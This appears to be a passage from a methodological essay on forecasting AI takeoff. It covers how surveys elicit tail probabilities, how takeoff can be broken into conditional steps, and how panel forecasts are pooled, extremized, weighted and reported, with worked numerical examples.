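For most quantities, LEAP instead asks forecasters for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, then fits a beta or gamma distribution (two standard families of curves) to the three answers. This is quick, but forecasters don't say how the top quarter of their probability is spread.

Suppose a forecaster's median estimate is that effective compute will grow threefold next year, with quartiles of 2 and 4.5. Growth of more than 27-fold would be more than three years of median growth in one year, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. We can calculate the chance of that by fitting a curve to the logarithm of growth. On the log scale, each quartile is ln 1.5, or about 0.405, from the median.

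If the forecast is lognormal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, whose quartiles are 0.674 standard deviations from the centre. One standard deviation is therefore 0.405/0.674 = 0.601 on the log scale. The threshold is ln(27/3) = 2.197 above the median, or 3.65 standard deviations, so the chance of exceeding it is about 0.013%.

A Student *t* curve with three degrees of freedom has its quartiles 0.765 units from the median. One unit is therefore 0.405/0.765 = 0.530, which puts the threshold 4.14 units above the median. Because this curve has heavier tails, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 1.3%.

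| Curve | Chance of more than 9-fold growth | Chance of more than 27-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | About 1.5% | Less than 0.00001% |
| Lognormal | 3.4% | 0.013% |
| Student *t*, on the log scale | 6.5% | 1.3% |

The lognormal and Student *t* curves match all three answers exactly, and the gamma curve is off by only one or two percentage points. Yet the probabilities they imply for a threefold speed-up differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A careful forecaster could agree with any row. If a survey reports the gamma figure, the near-zero probability comes from the researcher's choice of curve, and the forecaster may never have considered that probability.

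Combining many people's curves helps a little. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. A few people with very high medians will therefore put some probability in the combined tail. But how much each person adds to the extremes still depends on that person's curve.

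The only way to learn what forecasters think about the tail is to ask them about it directly. Extra percentiles, such as the 95th, help but are not enough, since 27-fold growth could lie far beyond them. Percentiles also confuse some people. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared them with direct probabilities among 1,147 people, and some of the percentile answers were out of order. A direct question about an extreme event can make people overestimate it, so a questionnaire should collect the quartiles first and the tail afterwards, then show forecasters any conflict between them.

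### What the percentage refers to

A figure such as 23% can be a probability, a share of a panel or a share of forecasters. In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened.

Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks everyone will recognise it if it comes. That forecaster expects, on average, 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A second forecaster is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. Both answer 23%, but if they were asked for the chance that most panellists will choose the rapid scenario, the first would say 23% and the second 0%.

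After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report within about a month. One of the researchers had defended the original presentation because predicting a panel's verdict is a recognised way to reward accuracy when a question has no objective answer. That is a sensible way to resolve the question, but the resulting forecast is still an expected share, not a probability.

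The same paper contains another 23%, the share of experts whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was at least 90%. This isn't a probability either, because an expert with a median of 85% doesn't count towards it, even if they thought there was a 40% chance of a score of at least 90%.

The scenarios were also too broad to be very informative about takeoff. Panellists had to choose the best match from three, so an intelligence explosion would count as "rapid", along with every other outcome that best matched that scenario. Even the "slow" scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The researcher who defended the question agreed that it was not designed for extreme possibilities.

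A question can also measure the official recognition of an event even though its readers care about the event itself, as happened with the Millennium Prize's waiting rule. Asking separately about the event and its recognition avoids this problem.

Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' survey, the 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years away when researchers named a year and 34 years away when they gave probabilities, although both versions ask about the same probability distribution. If the yearly chance were constant, the first answer would imply a 7.8% chance within two years and the second a 4.0% chance.

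AI Impacts dealt with this by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaging the curves from both groups. The resulting date of 2047 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years. They also note that the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116, while the date for outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. Because the date for automating all occupations changed so much in one year, it is a weak basis for any calculation about the next few years.

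Nobody knows whether forecasters are more accurate when they give the probability of an event by a set year or the year by which it reaches a set probability, so a survey should use both versions. Each forecaster can also answer both. Someone who says the chance will reach 10% by 2040, and then gives a 2% chance by 2040, can decide which answer to keep.

### Breaking takeoff into steps

Forecasters can also split a takeoff into smaller questions: whether AI will automate AI research, how much this will speed up research, and what will hold it back. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* argues that questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" reveal a person's model of the world and make it easier to compare with someone else's. In the METR pilot, for example, the groups disagreed much less about a speed-up when asked to assume that AI could handle month-long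 research projects.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, models the later steps. It assumes that AI has already fully automated AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. These estimates don't cover whether or when full automation will happen.

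The most important number in the model is *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes two months when *r* is 0.5 and about three weeks when *r* is 2.

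| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |

If the value is above 1, progress accelerates until it approaches some physical limit, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, so the evidence doesn't settle which will happen.

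In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, modelled a longer chain, from a superhuman programmer that makes AI research 5 times as fast, to a superhuman researcher (25 times), to a superintelligent researcher (250 times). For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI's help and divided that time by the speed-up. A step that would take people 20 years takes less than ten months at 25 times the speed. The project's later model, released at the end of 2025 and updated during 2026, replaces these jumps with gradual automation. AI first takes over coding and then "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. The model treats computing power for experiments as a separate input.

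One objection is that the shape of such a model can determine its answer. The pseudonymous critic titotal argued this in 2025 about the part of *AI 2027* that predicted when AI would become a superhuman programmer. One version assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten times the period the first one takes, so the model predicts a very early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

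Other critics expect computing power to hold research back. A standard economic formula for the speed of research is

speed = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power, both equal to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and *C* stays at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ). The limit is 32 times today's speed if ρ is −0.2, 4 times if it is −0.5, and only twice if it is −1, which would rule out a threefold speed-up from labour alone.

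Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this relationship in 2025 with data on four AI companies. Labour could readily replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest models. Anthropic's acceleration without faster growth in computing power is evidence against the tightest limits, but it doesn't show what would happen at 10 or 30 times today's research labour.

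Multiplying the steps' probabilities together creates its own error. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI research is easy to speed up, and each step towards a takeoff has a 50% chance. In the other, it is hard to speed up, and each step has a 10% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world we are in should give each step a 30% chance.

| Number of steps | Multiplying 30% each time | Correct probability |
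|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.6% |

Success at one step is evidence that we are in a world where progress is easy, so the later steps become more likely. The remedy is to ask how likely each step is, assuming the earlier ones have happened. A forecaster who keeps adding steps without making this assumption can drive any probability below 1%.

A chain also leaves out other routes. Progress could speed up threefold because of a new training method that people discovered, even if AI had not automated research. The full calculation is

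P(*T*) = P(*A*) × P(*T*|*A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*T*|not *A*)

where *T* is a takeoff and *A* is the automation of AI research. People who only estimate the first product are implicitly setting the second to zero.

Conditional answers also don't show what causes what. Alexander points out that a party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory may not be its fault. Similarly, if AI automates research by 2028, AI progress was probably already unusually fast. P(*T*|*A*) includes this effect, which is fine for calculating the chance of a takeoff, but it would mislead a government that wanted to know how much banning automated research would slow progress.

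### A short questionnaire

The questions below combine these remedies. They assume that effective compute at the leading AI developer has recently grown about threefold a year, and their thresholds should change if the measured rate is different. Questions 2 and 4 each have two versions, and each version goes to a random half of the panel so that the organisers can measure the effect of the wording.

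1. By what factor will effective compute grow at the leading developer in 2028? Give your 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.
2. Divide 100% among these ranges: less than 3-fold, 3 to 9, 9 to 27, 27 to 81, and more than 81. (Second version: the last two ranges are merged.)
3. What is the chance of more than 27-fold growth in 2028? First choose a step: below 1 in 10,000, up to 1 in 1,000, up to 1 in 100, up to 1 in 10, up to 9 in 10, up to 99 in 100, up to 999 in 1,000, up to 9,999 in 10,000, or higher. Then give an exact figure. For comparison, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of at least one tail in ten tosses is 1,023 in 1,024.
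4. By the end of which year is there a 10% chance that at least one year of such growth has happened? And a 50% chance? (Second version: what is the chance by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2040?)
5. What is the chance that AI will do all AI research without human help by the end of 2027? If it does, what is the chance of more than 27-fold growth in 2028? If it doesn't, what is the chance?
6. What is the most likely reason for growth to be much faster than your median, and what is the most likely reason for it to be much slower?
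7. Your answers to question 5 imply a probability for question 3. For example, answers of 10%, 20% and 0.5% imply 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.005, or about 2.5%. If this differs from what you wrote, which answer would you change?

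## How combining forecasts can raise or erase a small probability

The usual methods for combining a panel's forecasts of a jump in AI progress into one number can give results that differ more than tenfold when some of the forecasts are small. Under one of these methods, a single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero, whatever the other forecasters say.

### Three rules and one example

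Suppose five forecasters give a jump probabilities of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The mean of their forecasts is 7.2%, while the median, or middle forecast, is 5%.

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). We then multiply the five odds and take the fifth root:

(0.25 × 0.1111 × 0.0526 × 0.0101 × 0.0010)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0272

Odds of 0.0272 correspond to a probability of 0.0272/1.0272, or 2.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so statisticians also call this rule the logarithmic pool.

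Some organisers then extremize the result, pushing it further towards 0 or 1. They usually multiply the log odds by a factor, which is the same as raising the odds to that power. With a factor of 1.5, the odds become 0.0272^1.5, or 0.0045, which is a probability of 0.45%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | The same, extremized by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% | 7.2% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.45% |
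| 20%, 10%, 5%, 1%, 0% | 7.2% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 90%, 60%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% | 31% | 5% | 8.6% | 2.8% |

The same five people can therefore produce a forecast of 7.2% or one near zero. The last row shows a weakness of the median, which stays at 5% even if two of the five become convinced that a jump is likely.

### How one zero overrules everyone

The geometric mean multiplies forecasts together, so a single zero makes the result zero, whether there are four other forecasts or 400. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and describes it as useful when each member of a group should be able to block an outcome they detest. It is much less useful in forecasting, where a zero may just come from someone who rounded down. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, point out that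 the rule also gives no answer if one forecaster says 0% and another says 100%.

Theorists accept the veto because the logarithmic pool has another property they value, called external Bayesianity. If everyone agrees on how strong a new piece of evidence is, the group should reach the same forecast whether it combines its forecasts before or after updating on that evidence. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the theory of such "opinion pools" in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain conditions, only the logarithmic pool has this property.

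Suppose two forecasters put the probability of a sudden jump at 10% and 1%, and then evidence arrives that is ten times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Averaging their probabilities gives 37% if they combine forecasts before updating on the evidence, and 31% if they update first. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 25% in either order.

The usual way to prevent a veto is to replace zeros with a small positive number, called a floor. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues mention 1% and 99% as typical limits but know of no principled way to choose them. The choice of floor matters a great deal in a small group. The table shows the result for the five forecasters when the lowest forecast is zero.

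| Zero replaced with | Geometric mean of odds | The same, extremized by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1% | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.45% |
| 0.01% | 1.7% | 0.22% |
| One in a million | 0.68% | 0.06% |

A floor can also raise the group's forecast when one forecaster lowers theirs. If the organisers replace only exact zeros with 1%, a forecaster who lowers their answer from 0.1% to zero raises the group's forecast from 2.6% to 4.1%. The choice of floor matters less in larger groups. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million divides the pooled odds by about six in a group of five, but only by 1.2 in a group of 50.

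Powell and colleagues avoid floors by extremizing the ordinary mean of the forecasts. In the example, this turns a mean of 7.2% into 2.1%, whether the lowest forecast is 0.1% or zero.

### What the mean and the geometric mean assume

Taking the geometric mean of forecasters' odds is equivalent to averaging their log odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log odds measure the strength of evidence, so if all the forecasters started from the same probability, this average gives the forecast of an imaginary expert who received the average of their evidence.

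When forecasts differ, taking the geometric mean of odds also guarantees a better logarithmic score than you would expect from copying one of the forecasters at random. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, for which the geometric mean of odds is about 3% and the mean is 25%. Using the 3% improves the score by about 0.32 (in natural logarithms) whether or not the event happens, and no other way of combining the two forecasts can guarantee more. This doesn't mean that 3% is the right probability.

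The mean is the right rule when exactly one forecaster has the right model and nobody knows which. If 10% and 1% come from two incompatible models of AI progress, each with an even chance of being right, the probability of a jump is 5.5%. The order of updating also stops being a problem, because evidence of a jump favours the model with the higher probability of a jump. That model's weight rises from 50% to 64%, and with the new weights the mean is 37% in either order.

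*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises another objection to the geometric mean. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log odds for each outcome separately gives each one 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. Rescaling the three numbers fixes the total, but the answers may then depend on how the questionnaire divides up the outcomes.

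*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defends the mean as a fair compromise but not as the best use of a group's information. For that purpose, it recommends geometric averaging if the forecasters share their information, and multiplying the probabilities if each has private information. If the five forecasters in the example had all started at 50% and seen entirely separate evidence, multiplying would give a combined probability of about one in 68 million.

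Forecasters of AI jumps differ in both their models and their evidence, so neither the mean of their probabilities nor the geometric mean of their odds is clearly the right way to combine their forecasts. In METR's survey, superforecasters gave some extreme consequences of AI less than 0.5%, and experts gave them more than 18%. Combining 0.5% and 18% with equal weights gives about 9% with the mean and about 3% with the geometric mean of odds, both well above the superforecasters' figure.

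### Why extremizing usually helps

An average of good forecasts is often too cautious. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The combined forecast should also be 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 4/5 if they saw different tosses. Any average of their forecasts is 2/3 in both cases.

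In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues give two reasons why combined forecasts can be too close to 50%. First, nobody can go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end of the scale mostly push the mean towards 50%. Suppose three people should all say 1%, but one says 0.1% and another says 10%. The mean is 3.7%, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are both about 1%. The second reason affects all three averages. People know that they have seen only part of the evidence, so they keep their forecasts closer to 50% than the group's combined evidence would justify.

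Extremizing has worked well on ordinary geopolitical questions. In 2014 Satopää, Baron and others compared several rules on 69 such questions answered by about 1,300 people. An extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the best factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. That uncertainty matters much more for small probabilities than for those near 50%. For the five forecasters in the example, a factor of 1.16 gives 1.5% and a factor of 3.92 gives about one in 1.4 million.

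### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

Extremizing corrects for forecasters having separate evidence, but it moves the combined forecast in the wrong direction if they started from a low probability. The table shows what the combined forecast should be when two people both say 5%.

| Where both forecasters started | If they saw the same evidence | If they saw separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
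| 50% | 5% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% |

In the last row, each forecaster found evidence that raised the chance from 1% to 5%. Two separate pieces of such evidence should raise the chance well above 5%, but ordinary extremizing lowers it below 5% because the method treats 50% as everyone's starting point.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) therefore measures extremeness as distance from the base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. The paper's method was more accurate than existing methods in tests on loan defaults and faulty used cars, where the base rates were 8.5% and 12.3%. However, it combined forecasts from algorithms that had many thousands of past cases to learn from.

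Nobody knows the base rate for a jump in AI. The estimates based on other technologies ranged from 0.2% to 6% over ten years. Extremizing the 2.6% from the example by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 1.7% if we use a base rate of 6%, but raises it to 9% if we use 0.2%.

Forecasters who share information also need less extremizing. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that if experts share enough of their evidence, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average. They add that sharing is common because experts often have similar training and use similar models. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that close-knit teams need little extremizing and forecasters with very different sources need a lot. Satopää and colleagues found that teams of superforecasters needed little or none. People who forecast AI progress mostly read the same benchmark results and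 often extend the same trend lines, so they are more like a team than people who saw separate coin tosses.

A shared bias is an even bigger problem. If all the forecasters lean towards "no change", averaging removes their individual errors but leaves the bias, and extremizing then multiplies it. Extremizing would have turned the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad medal into 0.36%.

### Tests on real questions

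The median's gain of about one standard deviation in the 2022 tournament is good evidence for combining forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also found weak evidence that the median beat a rule that predicted no change. But we can learn little about small probabilities from these results, because most of the unlikely events did not happen, and a rule that lowered every small probability would have scored well too.

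In a larger test, Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) compared rules for combining forecasts on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives logarithmic scores, where lower is better.

| Rule | Recent forecasts count more | All forecasts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.340 | 0.377 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 50% | 0.350 | 0.391 |
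| Geometric mean of odds | 0.370 | 0.410 |
| Median | 0.381 | 0.418 |
| Mean | 0.392 | 0.439 |

The order is the same in both columns. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean by 0.047, while switching from the mean to the geometric mean gave an improvement of only 0.029, so a panel's organisers may gain more by asking everyone to update their forecasts than by changing how they combine them.

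The extremized results benefit from hindsight, because the 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved yes, and Sevilla chose the second row's factor to suit them. The top row uses a factor that approaches 1.73 for large groups, taken from a theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. Neyman advised Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data, and suspects that people should extremize less when the forecasts are close together. Metaculus users also became much better calibrated after 2020, so there was less caution to correct.

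These questions hardly test small probabilities. More than a third of the events happened, so most of the questions weren't about unlikely events. The script that Sevilla adapted for the test handles only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so the data probably contain no zeros and no forecasts of 0.1%. Even if 100 of the 899 questions had a true chance of 1%, we would expect only one of those events to happen. The geometric mean's lead is therefore a reason to use it for ordinary questions, but it doesn't show whether 7.2% or 2.6% is the better forecast of a jump.

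### Giving better forecasters more weight

All the rules so far can give some forecasters more weight than others. The best-known method for choosing the weights is the classical model, which the Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s for risk analysis. It has four steps:

1. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a set of test questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.
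2. The organisers count how many answers fall into each of the four ranges between and beyond those percentiles. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares should be about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.
3. They multiply this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.
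4. They take the weighted mean of the experts' distributions for the questions they care about.

Suppose the correct answers to 20 test questions fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 into one expert's four ranges. That expert's calibration score is about 0.62. A second expert, with 5 answers in each range, scores about 0.00014. If their ranges were equally wide, the first expert would get over 4,000 times the second's weight. Because scores can differ this much, a few people often end up with nearly all the weight.

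In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. The weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33. Robert Clemen's earlier check of 14 studies found a much less certain advantage. The method is probably worth using where good test questions exist. But 20 questions about 5th and 95th percentiles don't measure how well someone judges a 0.1% chance, and a cut-off could remove the only person who takes a jump seriously.

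Organisers could instead weight forecasters by their past accuracy on AI, which would favour experts over superforecasters. For METR's threefold speed-up, the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Equal weights give a mean of 14%, and weights of three to one in the experts' favour give 17%. Raising the ratio to 65 to one, which would treat the four AI results in the 2022 tournament as independent, gives only 19.8%. The choice of weights has a limited effect here because a weighted mean must lie between the two groups' forecasts.

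For long-term risks, weighting participants by their tournament scores would change the combined forecast even less, because their accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of those risks.

Powell and colleagues use the pattern of forecasts to look for a minority that might be better informed. If a few people give much higher probabilities than the rest, the distribution is skewed upwards, and the formula can shift the combined forecast towards the minority or away from it. Its direction and size are set using past questions whose answers are known. The formula improved accuracy on geopolitical and general-knowledge questions, but there is no comparable set of resolved questions about jumps in AI.

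### Recalibration and caps

If past forecasts were consistently too extreme or too cautious, organisers can correct new ones with a formula. A common method, called Platt scaling, replaces the log odds *L* with

*a* + *b* × *L*

Organisers choose *a* and *b* to give the best scores on past questions. The formula extremizes forecasts if *b* is above 1 and moves them towards the middle if *b* is below 1. With *a* at zero and *b* at 0.7, for example, 0.1% becomes 0.8%. A positive *a* raises every forecast, which could correct a consistent bias towards "no".

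Most of the recent evidence comes from AI forecasting systems. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in two Metaculus tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In a separate test on 177 questions, it improved one system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, although that system's results did not hold up on different questions.

A cap is simpler, since it only forbids forecasts outside a range such as 1% to 99%. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament, 38% of the prize-winning bots used one. Of these winners, 47% of the top 15 capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the bottom half. People who use caps may also be more careful in other ways, so the caps may not explain the whole difference.

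Caps work partly because of how forecasts are scored. Under the logarithmic score, raising a forecast from 0.1% to 1% lowers the score by 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 2.3 if it does. The cap therefore improves the average score if such events happen more than about 0.4% of the time. Bots blunder often enough for the cap to help. Some have, for example, mistaken an open question for a settled one or confused units.

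A 1% floor protects against blunders, but it isn't an estimate of how often rare events happen. It also stops a panel from distinguishing a one-in-100 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, which defeats the purpose of asking about extreme outcomes. Showing forecasters their extreme answers and asking them to confirm that they understood the question would protect better. Recalibration has a similar limit. Bots answer hundreds of ordinary questions, but the values of *a* and *b* that suit forecasts between 5% and 95% may be quite wrong at 0.1%.

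### What to publish beside the number

No rule is reliably best for small probabilities, so organisers should publish enough for readers to see how much the choice matters. For the five forecasters in the example, a short report could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 5 |
| Median | 5% |
| Lowest and highest | 0.1% and 20% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 2 of 5 |
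| Share who gave exactly zero | None |
| Mean | 7.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% |

The median would stay the same if the top two forecasts rose to 90% and 60%, so the organisers should also report the share of forecasts above several thresholds chosen in advance, such as 1%, 10% and 50%. In a panel as small as METR's, they could instead publish every answer without names. Large panels can publish the quartiles and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

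Reporting the combined forecast under more than one rule shows whether a decision depends on the choice of rule. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if a jump happened, so it is worth buying if the chance of a jump is above 5%. The mean is above 5%, the geometric mean is below it, and the median is exactly 5%. A government should then look into why the forecasters disagree before relying on any of the three numbers. If the precaution would instead prevent a $1 billion loss, the threshold falls to 0.1%. All three numbers are above that, so the disagreement hardly matters.

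### Why not just raise the number?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, which gives some reason to expect low figures for its abilities to be too low. But nobody has enough resolved forecasts of jumps to say whether the right multiplier is 1.5 or 10, so someone adjusting a panel's 1% before publishing it could choose 5% or almost any other figure they like.

The forecasters may also have made the same correction already. They know about the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize Problems, and between 2025 and 2026 LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact. If forecasters double a 1% estimate because of past surprises, and the organisers and then a government adviser each double it again for the same reason, the estimate reaches 8% because the same evidence has been counted three times.

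If an adjusted forecast turns out badly, it is also hard to tell whether the panel or the adjustment was at fault. Organisers who still want to adjust should publish the original figure as well, so that they can score both versions as the questions resolve. They should fix the formula before they see the answers and apply it to every question of the same kind, even when a higher number would be inconvenient. Until there are enough results to set a formula, it is better to show the panel its past errors and let the forecasters revise their own answers.
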